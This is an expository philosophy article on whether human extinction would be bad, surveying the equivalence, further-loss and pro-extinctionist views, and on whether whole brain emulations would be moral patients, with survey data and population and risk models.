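# Whether Human Extinction Is Bad and Whether Brain Emulations Matter Morally

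## What do the two questions ask?

Human extinction is the permanent end of humanity, which ordinarily means the end of the species *Homo sapiens*. The first question is whether this would be bad, and whether it would be bad for reasons beyond the suffering and deaths along the way. Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for running a working copy of a particular person's brain as software. The second question is whether a mind running as software would matter morally for its own sake, or only for its usefulness to someone else.

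The first question is fairly new, and few philosophers worked on the ethics of extinction until about two decades ago. For most of Western history, nearly everyone thought human extinction was impossible. Many believed in the Great Chain of Being, the idea that nature contains a complete series of creatures and that God would let none of them disappear. Christians also expected the world to end in eternal life rather than with nobody left. Georges Cuvier and other naturalists discredited the Great Chain in the early nineteenth century, and Christian belief weakened among educated people later that century.

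### Going extinct and being extinct

A person who fears death may fear the process of dying, the state of being dead, or both. Some people dread the pain that dying may involve but care little about no longer existing, while others would dread no longer existing even if they were sure of a painless death. Extinction can be divided in the same way. Going extinct is the process by which humanity ends, and being extinct is the later state in which no humans exist.

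Two imagined cases show the difference between the process of going extinct and the state of being extinct. In one, a pandemic kills everyone within a week. In the other, people everywhere freely decide to have no children, live contentedly, and die of old age, so that the species is gone in about 120 years. The processes are very different, but they lead to the same state. Anyone who thinks the second ending would still be a great loss must think there is something bad about being extinct, because there is nothing to object to in the process.

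The word "extinction" also needs defining. In Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres announced a survey of philosophers and explained that most of its questions were about "terminal extinction", in which the population falls to zero, stays there forever, and leaves no successors. The last condition rules out the case in which *Homo sapiens* disappears by turning into a new species.

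*Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) compares two complete histories of the world that share the same past. In one, humans go extinct by a certain date, and in the other they do not. The question is which history is better. This differs from asking whether human life has been worth it overall, or whether, as Schopenhauer thought, the earth would have done better to stay as lifeless as the moon. Surviving past the date does not guarantee a long future, so one also has to ask how well things are likely to go from there.

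We can misjudge how bad extinction is by comparing it with the wrong alternative history. Mogensen borrows a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a young woman steps in front of a bus and dies. McMahan compares her death with what would have happened if there had been no crash, holding the rest of her life fixed. If we instead imagined that the crash had just failed to kill her, she would have lived only a few more weeks with terrible injuries, and we would wrongly conclude that she lost very little by dying. Mogensen treats extinction the same way, comparing a lethal pandemic with a world where the pandemic never happened, rather than one where it left a few starving survivors who died soon afterwards.

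On this framing, everything that matters in the two futures counts, including what happens to animals. Animals could survive human extinction. An engineered pandemic, for instance, would be unlikely to threaten species only distantly related to humans.

The word "good" can also mislead. A reader of Torres's announcement on Daily Nous objected to a survey item on whether a world without humanity would be good. Read literally, the item is about whether such a world would be good in itself, but most people would take it to be about whether that world would be *better* than one with humans in it. A person could think it would be better without thinking it would be good in itself.

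### Bad, and wrong

"Would it be bad?" is a question about outcomes. Philosophers call a theory that ranks outcomes from better to worse an axiology. "Would it be wrong to cause it, or to allow it?" is a question about conduct, which philosophers answered separately in Torres's survey. If an asteroid that no one could have deflected killed everybody, the outcome might be as bad as any that a war could produce, but nobody would have done anything wrong. Mogensen assumes that axiology has some bearing on what we ought to do, but leaves open whether other things do too.

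The two can also differ in the other direction. Suppose that humanity decides unanimously to bring about its own extinction. On some plausible views this would not be wrong, because it would wrong no one. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, reply that it would wrong our forebears, who gave up life and livelihood for posterity and whose sacrifices would become less worthwhile. Whether or not their argument succeeds, it depends on what the living owe to the dead rather than on any estimate of how happy future people would have been.

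### Three families of answer

Almost everyone who writes on the subject agrees that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Torres sorts the positions by what they add to that view.

According to the *equivalence view*, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad, so the childless ending described above would not be bad at all. A catastrophe that killed everyone would still be the worst possible, but only because no other could have as many victims.

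On the *further-loss view*, being extinct is a loss over and above whatever people suffer on the way there. Holders of this view disagree about what the loss consists in. James Fanciullo, a philosopher at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, separates those who point to the welfare of future lives from those who add some value belonging to humanity itself, such as a "final" value, meaning a value it has for its own sake. (He rejects these additions.)

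The *pro-extinctionist view* is that human extinction would be better than humanity's continued existence, perhaps because human lives contain so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to other creatures. Most people who hold this view think it would be wrong to kill people to bring about extinction. They favour extinction through people choosing not to have children, though a few on the fringe have called for worse methods.

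If a catastrophe kills more and more people over a week, we can plot how bad it is against the number of deaths. Advocates of all three views can draw the same rising line up to the death of the last person. At that point, the equivalence theorist draws the line flat. The further-loss theorist draws a jump upwards, whose size depends on how much they think is lost. The pro-extinctionist draws a drop, but can still think the week was horrific.

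### Lives that go well or badly, and beings that matter

Arguments about what would be lost through extinction need a way to describe how good lives are. *Lifetime welfare* is how well a whole life goes for the one who lives it, so a life with some dreadful years can still have high lifetime welfare. Mogensen reports that, on the most widely accepted view of why early death is bad, death harms a person to the extent that her life as a whole would have been better had she not died then.

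The scale of lifetime welfare has a zero point that separates lives worth living from lives not worth living. Philosophers have tried several times to define this point rigorously and have not agreed on a definition, but most theories about the value of adding people to the world rely on it.

Zero on this scale is a level that an actual life can have, which is different from never existing. In Mogensen's tables of imagined outcomes, a person who exists gets a number, such as 5, and a person who never exists gets a separate symbol. The distinction matters because we ordinarily compare outcomes by asking who is better off. If Anna has 5 in one outcome and 6 in another, the second is better for her. If the second outcome instead keeps Anna at 5 and adds Ben, also at 5, Ben has no level in the first outcome to compare with. We need a theory to decide whether his existence makes the outcome better,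 and the theories conflict.

All this concerns the lives of *moral patients*, beings that matter morally for their own sake. Such beings are said to have moral standing. Someone who smashes a violin may wrong its owner, but doesn't wrong the violin. Most people think that kicking a stray dog wrongs the dog itself, even though it has no owner. A moral patient need not be able to tell right from wrong. Babies can't, but they are still moral patients.

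Philosophers often refer to two mental capacities when they discuss which beings are moral patients. *Phenomenal consciousness* is having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the subject. A bather feels scalding water, whereas a thermostat registers heat but presumably feels nothing. *Sentience* is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A creature that saw colours and heard sounds but never enjoyed or minded anything would be conscious without being sentient. Many philosophers hold that sentience is necessary and sufficient for moral standing. Others think that consciousness alone might be enough, or preferences without any experience, or simply being alive. Philosophers also disagree about whether all moral patients count equally, so that a mouse's pain would matter as much as an identical pain in a human.

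### What an emulation is

An *emulation* is software that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has emulated a human brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes in detail how it might be done. This roadmap grew out of an Oxford workshop for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and related fields. The method it describes requires three things.

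The first is to scan a brain. With the most plausible methods, technicians would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into pieces small enough for their equipment, and image every piece, tracking each cell from one cut face to the next. The finest nerve fibres can measure 50 nanometres across or less (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The workshop's consensus was that the scan would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

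The next step is to infer a working model from the images. Programs would correct distortions, trace each cell, find the synapses (the junctions where nerve cells pass signals to one another), identify the types of cell, and estimate the quantities that govern how each part responds. The result would be a database of parts and connections, to which the builders would add rules for how each part's state changes over time. Sandberg and Bostrom stress that no one would have to understand how the brain as a whole produces thought. Knowing the parts and the local rules might be enough.

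The last step is to run the model. A computer applies the rules repeatedly, while a simulated body, and perhaps simulated surroundings, provide the input a brain normally gets from its senses.

All of this assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that at some level between the atom and the whole brain, the finer details stop affecting what happens at higher levels. Computers have such a level, so a programmer can emulate an old computer on a new one by reproducing its logical operations and ignoring the electric currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids don't, because small eddies keep affecting large ones. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that the right level for a brain lay between the firing of individual neurons and the chemistry inside them. If the brain had no such level, emulation would be infeasible.

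How does an emulation differ from a program that merely imitates a person's talk? Suppose that a program has processed every letter and recording a woman left behind, and now answers questions in her manner so well that her friends are taken in. It has her outward behaviour, at least in conversation. Sandberg and Bostrom draw the line by saying that a simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that lead to them. They also put this in symbols. Let a system have a state *x* that changes according to a rule *f*, given an input *I*, and let it produce an output *O* that depends on its state:

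$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A second system has its own state *X*, its own rule *F* and its own way *G* of turning states into outputs. It simulates the first system if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its states can also be matched one to one with the first system's states so that *F* is the same rule as *f*. The letter-writing program could get the outputs right with a rule quite unlike anything in the woman's brain.

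The strict definition is too demanding because a real brain is noisy and very plausibly chaotic, so even two nearly identical copies would soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that an emulation stay within the range expected of the original if it were subject to the same noise.

None of this makes an emulation conscious by definition. The roadmap's success criteria list fooling people who knew the original, having subjective experiences, and being the same person as the original as separate achievements, and Sandberg and Bostrom don't examine any of them. Some other definitions do include consciousness. In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns quotes Bostrom's earlier definition of an "upload", a mind moved from a brain to a computer. On that definition, a successful transfer would preserve the original mind's consciousness, memories, skills and values. A successful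 upload would then be conscious by definition, and the open question would be whether anyone could ever make one.

### Where the questions meet

One link between the two questions is how to count future people. The largest estimates of how many people could ever live include vast numbers who would exist only in software. If such people would not be moral patients, a further-loss theorist who cares about future welfare has to leave them out, which makes the loss smaller. If they would be, the size of the loss still depends on whether their lives would be good or bad overall. Mogensen notes that some expect digital minds to make an extremely good or an extremely bad contribution to the future, partly because they would be cheap to copy. On the equivalence view, the number of people who never come into existence makes no difference to how bad extinction is, whether those people would have been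 biological or digital.

The other is a future, described by Mogensen, in which no human organisms survive but billions upon billions of emulated minds do. These minds derive from scans of *Homo sapiens* made long ago, and each has a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. Mogensen expects many people to find this future very different in value from what they usually picture as human extinction. Part of the difficulty is that philosophers dispute what "humanity" means, and Finneron-Burns would say that humanity had ended. The second question also bears on this case. The emulations might talk, quarrel and give concerts as people do now, but to know what had become of humanity, we would still have to ask whether any of them felt anything.

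## Is extinction bad only for the people alive when it happens?

If humanity ended because people freely stopped having children, it would be hard to say whom this had hurt. The living would have had their full lives, and the people who might have followed would never have existed. Holders of the equivalence view think it is hard to identify a victim because there wouldn't be one.

### Narveson's argument

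The philosopher Jan Narveson gave this thought its classic form in 1967, in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*. Utilitarians want there to be as much happiness as possible, which seems to mean that they must want as many happy children as possible, since each one adds to the total. Narveson replied that utilitarians care about happiness because they care about the people who have it. To increase someone's happiness is to make her happier than she would otherwise have been. Conceiving a happy child does not do this, because the child was not in some less happy condition beforehand. And if the parents decide against it, no child goes without anything. (He later turned this into a slogan, that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.)

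According to this argument, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and never existing is not worse for people who never exist. So an end to births, taken by itself, makes nothing worse. Narveson accepted this conclusion. He thought there would be nothing bad about everyone choosing to have no children, even if humanity died out as a result, and that we have no obligation to keep the species going.

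Philosophers call principles like the first premise "person-affecting". It is plausible because famine, theft and torture all have victims, and we would be suspicious of a minister who said that a policy had made things worse without making anyone worse off. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, agrees with Narveson that extinction cannot harm people who never exist, but he rejects the principle. He thinks that a history of the world can be worse without being worse for anyone, because it contains less of what makes lives good. Most of the disagreement about extinction is about whether that is possible.

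### What could someone object to?

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a conclusion close to Narveson's, but she starts from a theory of wrongness, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On this theory, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. To apply the test, we find the strongest objection any person would have, on her own behalf, to a principle permitting the act. We then compare it with the strongest objection anyone would have to forbidding the act. Objections from different people do not add up, so a billion mild headaches never outweigh one death.

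Finneron-Burns considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two can count.

Being prevented from existing drops out because nobody has that objection. Contractualists do not ignore the future. If we bury nuclear waste carelessly and it poisons a village in three hundred years, the villagers will be real people with a real complaint against us. But no one will ever be in a position to complain that we failed to create her. (Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, take issue with what Finneron-Burns assumes here about merely possible people.)

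The loss of civilisation is excluded for a different reason. The end of mathematics might be terrible, but it is not a burden on any particular person. A living mathematician who despairs because no one will continue her work does have an objection of her own, but her despair counts as part of the psychological trauma.

Finneron-Burns's conclusion is only about wrongness, so someone could accept it and still think the world would be worse without civilisation. We need Narveson's premise or something like it to reach the equivalence view as a claim about what is *bad*.

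### A massacre, an instant end and a free choice

If killers hunted down everyone on Earth, the case would be as clear as possible on either argument. Eight billion people would suffer and lose their lives, and every one of them could reject a principle that allowed it.

Suppose everyone dies at the same instant, without pain or warning. Nobody is afraid or grieves, so if this ending is bad, the deaths alone must make it bad. Epicurus taught that death is nothing to us, since we are never around to experience being dead. An equivalence theorist who agrees with him has to say that the instant death of eight billion people would not be bad.

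Most of us would take this as a reason to reject Epicurus, and there are independent reasons too. Handfield points out in *A good exit* that death can deprive us of benefits even if we are not there to notice. On this account, the instant ending is nearly as bad as the massacre, lacking only the terror and pain. A contractualist may not need to decide whether Epicurus is right, because people also have reason to object to someone else deciding when they die.

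One easy defence of the equivalence view is that nobody will be around to mind after extinction. This applies Epicurus's argument about death to the whole species, so anyone who rejects his argument can't use this defence. Anyone who thinks the dead can lose out without being around to mind has to explain why the unborn can't. The best answer is Narveson's. When a woman dies early, a particular person misses the years she would have had, but when a child is never conceived, there is never a person who misses anything.

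In the last case, everyone freely chooses to have no children. An equivalence theorist would say that this would not be bad, and a contractualist would say that it would not be wrong. But people could still be hurt. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) includes a scenario in which births stopped in 2024 and *Homo sapiens* would die out in 2134. However, services would collapse without people of working age, so extinction could come around 2089, when the youngest people would be about 65. An equivalence theorist would count the neglect and early deaths of those last decades as bad, even though everyone had freely chosen childlessness. To avoid this objection, we have to imagine that someone has arranged good care for the last old people.

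We also have to imagine that everyone is content. Suppose instead that a few people long for humanity to continue, but there are too few of them to keep it going themselves. Their distress is bad on any view. But they probably can't reasonably reject a principle that lets the others remain childless, because the alternative would force people to have children they don't want, and those people seem to have the stronger objection.

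### How much can the view still condemn?

Someone could hold the equivalence view and devote her life to preventing extinction. Torres accepts the view with some qualifications and still favours strong measures against any catastrophe that might kill everyone. Torres argues in part that we badly underestimate such events. We feel the difference between three murders and four, but we barely notice one more death in a war that has already killed nearly two million.

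Torres also argues that extinction would cause suffering that other disasters don't, because people would know that humanity was ending. They could no longer comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world. Mary Shelley imagined such suffering two centuries ago in *The Last Man*, whose narrator outlives everyone else in a pandemic and is left desperately lonely. On Torres's account, killing the last one per cent of humanity could be worse than killing any other one per cent. But equivalence theorists cannot agree with Derek Parfit that the difference between killing 99 per cent of people and killing everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent.

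In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) gives the most detailed account of what it would be like to live near the end. He uses "afterlife" to mean other people's lives continuing after one's own death, and asks how we would feel if we knew there would be no afterlife. In his doomsday scenario, you live a normal lifespan but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He predicts that we would be dismayed. Few of us would dismiss the news because we wouldn't be there to see it, and we wouldn't weigh the end of torture against the end of joy to decide whether it was good. He also predicts that many of the things we do would seem less worth doing. Cancer research is his main example, since a cure may be a long way off and even one found tomorrow would help people only for a short time. People would also have less reason to start a family if the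 children were going to die within a month of their parents.

But the asteroid kills everyone you love, which alone might explain the dismay. So Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no one has been born for more than twenty-five years but nobody need die early. James still describes people sinking into apathy, and not only about long-term projects. The British government opens pornography shops to keep up interest in sex, and the narrator, an Oxford don, rarely enjoys books, music or wine any more. Scheffler doesn't rely on every detail of the novel. His "afterlife conjecture" is that in such a world people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them, and grow detached from them.

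Scheffler points out that everyone now alive will be dead before very long, yet world leaders do not hold crisis meetings about it. If the infertile world would be plunged into crisis, the existence of future strangers seems in some respects to matter more to us than our own survival. In a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he grants that the terror of death is deep, but says that the end of the human race would do more to stop us treating other things as mattering.

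The evidence for all this is weak. Scheffler admits that he is guessing how people would react, and a novelist's guesses are no better evidence. Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, doubted that we would stop caring about whatever we value for its own sake, which includes much more than comfort. People in the infertile world may instead be reacting to a shock, since they grew up expecting humanity to continue, whereas we all grow up knowing that we will die. Scheffler replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would lack confidence from the start. He may be right, but he says only that this seems plausible to him and has no actual case to support it.

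### Do later people matter, or only our attitudes to them?

An equivalence theorist can accept the conjecture completely. If, as it says, people in a dying world would lose what makes their lives good, going extinct is much worse for them than we might have thought, even when nobody dies early. The childless ending would then be harmless only for people quite unlike the ones Scheffler describes.

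Saying that the missing people matter in themselves is a further step. We care about future people for their own sake, but that doesn't show that their absence would make the world worse. Similarly, a lifelong fan of a small football club may care about its survival for the club's sake and be miserable when it folds. His misery is bad, but it does little to show that the world is worse for having one club fewer.

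Scheffler has an argument that might seem to close this gap. Nothing would matter to us without oxygen either, but oxygen is only a cause of our caring about things. The coming end of humanity would strike us as a *reason* why other things no longer mattered so much. So our reaction would at least present itself as a response to something that really was bad. But the bad thing might be the failure of our own projects. The cancer researcher has a reason to stop because her work can no longer do what she meant it to do. We don't also have to suppose that the universe is poorer without her patients. Scheffler himself is not defending the view that human existence has some overwhelming impersonal value. He says he finds that idea not very plausible and wants to explain why the survival of humanity matters *to us*. (He also holds that valuing things involves wanting them to last, which may point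 to a loss of another kind.)

The equivalence view is harder to defend in a variation on the infertile world where the last generation never finds out that it is the last. Well-meaning conspirators fake news of births in distant towns, so everyone works on happily until the end and there is no psychological harm. If we think the researcher's life still went less well than she believed, because her work was never going to reach anyone, then she has suffered a loss that came from the absence of people after her death. A strict equivalence theorist, who counts only suffering and lives cut short, has to deny that this is a loss. A theorist who counts it can still say that extinction is bad only for people who have lived, but part of its badness would then come from being extinct, with nobody there to take up the work, and not just from the process of going extinct.

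### Does it matter when the end comes?

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, explains our dismay at extinction without appealing to the happiness of people who will never live. He compares it to the feelings of a couple who planned to have children and discover they can't. Much of what a generation works for needs successors to carry it on, and the last generation has none. That is a real misfortune for them, but humanity cannot last forever, so some generation has to suffer it. As Handfield quotes him, Lenman concludes that "from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no very obvious difference" when extinction happens.

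Lenman rejects the objection that an early extinction would be like the death of a child. He thinks the comparison fails because a species has no natural lifespan, so whether our own time turns out to be humanity's childhood or its old age depends only on how long humanity lasts. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, finds Lenman's argument about timing convincing.

Handfield supports it with a pair of imagined histories. In one, a population the size of New York's lasts a fairly short time, and in the other, a population the size of Swindon's lasts far longer. Each life in one history has a counterpart in the other that is neither better nor worse, so the only relevant difference is how the lives are spread over time. Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer history, which suggests that lasting longer has no value in itself.

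But in real cases, lasting longer usually means that more people live. Lenman's argument shows that every history includes the misfortune of being last once, so that misfortune is roughly the same whether extinction comes early or late. The argument doesn't settle whether another ten thousand years of good lives would be worth having. Someone who holds the total view can agree with Lenman about the last generation's sorrow and still want extinction to come as late as possible.

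Handfield also argues that there is a reason to put off extinction even if the misfortune cancels out across histories. He sets this out in a simple model. Let *n* be the number of generations that will ever live. The wellbeing of generation *i* is

$$w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n)$$

where *p* stands for the private goods that a generation produces and enjoys itself, and *s* for the shared goods it gets from later generations carrying on what it began. Suppose that the tenth generation has private goods worth 6 and, if it is the last, no shared goods. An eleventh generation would continue its work, which would be worth 3 to the tenth. By having successors, the tenth moves from 6 to 9. The eleventh is now last, with a wellbeing of 6. It suffers the disappointment that the tenth escaped, but it is no worse off than it would have been, since it would otherwise not have existed. The same reasoning applies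 to having a twelfth generation, and so on. At every stage, delay benefits someone and makes no one worse off.

Handfield thinks this is the most powerful kind of reason we have to prolong the species. He calls such reasons partial because they depend on a generation's ties to its own successors, though he grants that a benevolent outsider would also give them some weight. They are strongest for people who live close to the time of extinction. Handfield remarks that if philosophers stopped work shortly after his death, this would threaten his projects far more than Plato's. Following the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, he assumes that our projects need successors for a substantial but finite time. If so, people alive today have much less reason of this kind to worry about extinction in a million years than the last generation will have.

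The successors also have to be connected to us. If aliens happened to produce the art and science we had hoped for from our descendants, that would not benefit our lives. Members of another species who inherited our culture, however, might serve as well as human successors. Handfield adds that his model can include sacrifices made long ago, if later people's actions can redeem them. That fits with Kaczmarek and Beard's claim that extinction would wrong our forebears. If both are right, extinction is also bad for many people who died long before it.

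In the same model, these reasons could also lead people to make things worse. Suppose conditions become so harsh that the eleventh generation would have private goods worth −8, and its members would rather not have lived. The tenth generation would still gain 3 by having successors. Handfield does not say whether creating such people harms them, but he thinks it makes things worse, so the last generations could face a conflict between their own attachments and what would be best overall. He considers such a conflict almost certain if humanity survives long enough. The Sun will make the Earth too hot to live on before swallowing it in about five billion years, and eventually the universe will have too little usable energy to support life anywhere. The case for ending humanity arises only when all the lives still to come would almost certainly be wretched, because later good lives might make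 up for a bad century or even twenty bad generations.

### The greatest of crimes?

The standard objection to the equivalence view predates these arguments. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Many people with no particular theory share some of this reaction. It seems wrong to them that the whole human future could disappear without anything bad having happened.

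The objection is stronger when existing people gain something from extinction. Da Silva notes that on a strictly person-affecting view, extinction is bad only if the people who exist lose more wellbeing by it than they gain. Suppose everyone knowingly takes a pill that spares them the aches of old age but leaves them sterile. If they are all slightly better off on balance, then on this view it is better that humanity should end.

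An equivalence theorist can answer that Sidgwick was a utilitarian who counted the happiness of all the people who might have lived, so his verdict assumes what Narveson denies. The theorist can argue that a crime must have a victim, and people who refuse to have children take nothing from anyone. A weaker reply is that whatever each person may do, all may do together. It is weaker because one boat can fish a lake harmlessly even if a thousand would ruin it. But ruining the lake leaves people hungry, and the equivalence theorist will ask who is harmed if everyone refuses to have children.

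The equivalence theorist can also explain why the pill seems such a bad bargain. Scheffler may be right that people like us need successors to care about much of what we do. If so, we would lose far more than we gained by taking the pill, and the trade would be bad on this view. It would be an improvement only for people who could know that they were the last and be no worse off for it. Anyone who thinks that even these people would be making a terrible mistake has to explain why by something other than the effect on their lives.

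## How much is lost if future people are never born?

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. He expected most people to disagree, since the first war already causes nearly all the deaths. But the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so extinction might remove almost all of civilised history.

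Parfit thought people could agree with him because they cared about future happiness or about what future people might achieve in science, the arts and morality. The argument from happiness is easier to put into numbers.

### Adding up lives

On the *total view*, one outcome is better than another if and only if its sum of lifetime welfare is greater. Let *N(x)* be the number of people who ever live in outcome *x*, and let *u* be the lifetime welfare of each. Then *x* is at least as good as *y* if and only if

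$$\sum_{i=1}^{N(x)} u_i(x) \;\ge\; \sum_{j=1}^{N(y)} u_j(y)$$

Each new life worth living adds to the sum, and it adds just as much however many people there are already.

Suppose that every year of life contains the same amount of welfare, and that a war kills all 8 billion people alive today, each of whom would otherwise have lived another 40 years. Together they would lose 320 billion years. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people were still to come. He assumed a steady population, lives of about 100 years, and a further ten million years for humanity, which he took to be typical of a successful species. Those people would live a total of 50,000 trillion years, about 156,000 times what the victims would lose.

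In Parfit's comparison, the victims of the 99 per cent war lose about 317 billion years of life. Killing the last 80 million people takes only another 3 billion years from the victims, but it also prevents the 50,000 trillion years that their descendants would have lived. Even if humanity had only a one in a thousand chance of reaching Sagan's total, and no future otherwise, the expected loss of future life would be 156 times the loss to everyone killed.

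If future lives were miserable on average, the same arithmetic would make extinction an enormous gain.

### Do other people agree with Parfit?

Parfit was right about what most people would say. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports a survey of 1,251 people in Britain that used a version of his comparison. The smaller catastrophe killed 80 per cent of people instead of 99, to make humanity's recovery more believable. In the control group, 83 per cent ranked no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst. Of those people, only 23 per cent thought the difference between 80 and 100 per cent dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, which the paper describes as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

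Other participants, chosen at random, read altered versions. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The percentages below are of the participants who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | What participants read | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
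| Sterility | 80% or 100% of people become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder | The control version, with a request to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | If humanity survives, it has a very long future, better than today in every way | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and forget the future. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when humans went extinct through sterility and nobody was killed, although the effect of sterility in the American sample was too small to rule out chance. Reminding people about long-term consequences also had a large effect, but the reminder made it fairly obvious what to think about, so some participants may have given the answer they thought was expected. In the utopia version, participants also read that extinction would destroy all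 human knowledge and culture, and some may have cared more about that than about the happy lives that would never be lived.

Oxford students gave similar answers: 37 per cent found extinction uniquely bad in the control version and 77 per cent did in the utopia version. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, the shares were 86 and 95 per cent. This group's agreement with Parfit therefore does not seem to depend on the future being described as a utopia.

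More recent surveys suggest that most people think extinction would be bad but don't make preventing it their top priority. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that between 66 and 70 per cent of participants in each of three samples, two American and one Chinese, thought extinction within a century would be bad. But when Americans ranked eight public priorities, preventing extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for objecting to extinction were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. These surveys suggest that many people have not thought about how much future there might be, though they don't show whether Parfit was right.

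### How many people could there be?

Sagan's estimate is small compared with later ones. Nick Bostrom's "conservative" figure of 10^16 lives assumes that Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and that each person lives for a century. The estimates are much larger if people settle other planets. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, multiply the number of lives a region could support each century by the number of centuries people might live there. Bostrom's *How big is the cosmic endowment* starts with the planets humans might reach, then considers how many lives computers could support.

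| Where people live | Assumptions | Lives | Digital people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | A billion people at a time for a billion years | 10^16 | No |
| Solar System | 10^19 lives a century for 10^8 centuries | 10^27 | No |
| Milky Way | 10^25 lives a century for 10^11 centuries | 10^36 | No |
| Reachable universe | A billion people at a time for a billion years on each of about 10^19 planets | 10^35 | No |
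| Milky Way | Simulated people on huge computers powered by stars | 10^45 | Yes |
| Reachable universe | The same, using the stars of every galaxy within reach | 10^58 | Yes |

The 10^35 estimate for the reachable universe is lower than the 10^36 for the Milky Way because it leaves out artificial habitats in space. Bostrom gets 10^58 by dividing the number of computations that all those stars could ever power by the number he thinks a simulated human lifetime would need.

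Only the 10^45 and 10^58 estimates presuppose emulations or other digital people. If software could never be a moral patient, we would have to drop both, and the largest remaining figure would be 10^36. That is smaller than 10^58 by a factor of 10^22 but still far more people than have ever lived.

These are estimates of how many people there *could* be. To get an expected number, we multiply each possible total by its probability and add up the results. An enormous population can therefore add more to the expected number than a modest one, even if it is much less likely. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, with ten billion lives a century, is enough for an expected 10^14 people. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates about 10^30 expected lives, most of them digital,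 and still gets about 10^28 on very pessimistic assumptions about settling space.

### Would those people have lived anyway?

We can blame a disaster for the loss of the people of the year 10,000 only if humanity would otherwise have lasted that long. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad (2023) argues that many estimates of what is at stake neglect this. He accepts the total view for the sake of argument and objects only to how these estimates are calculated.

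His simplest model comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has value *v*, and every century, including this one, carries the same risk *r* of extinction. For simplicity, a century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries of human life, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies similar reasoning to the population estimates. Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives falls to an expected 4 billion at a risk of 20 per cent, and to about 10^12 at 0.1 per cent.

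Now suppose we can reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* but can't affect later risks. Our chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If we survive, we get this century's value *v* and a future worth *v*(1−*r*)/*r*, which together come to *v/r*. So the reduction is worth

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

The size of the risk cancels out. Cutting a 20 per cent risk to 10 per cent raises the chance of a future worth five centuries by ten points, and cutting a 2 per cent risk to 1 per cent raises the chance of a future worth fifty centuries by one point. Both are worth half a century of human life. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century. In this model, a higher risk of extinction also shortens the future that would be saved, although people who think extinction is very likely often take that as a reason to work on preventing it.

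Bostrom has argued that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, because 10^-8 of 10^16 future lives is 10^8. Thorstad replies that this assumes we can add a one in a hundred million chance of surviving for all ten million centuries. Humanity has at least that chance only if the risk of extinction in each century is below about two in a million, but many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent.

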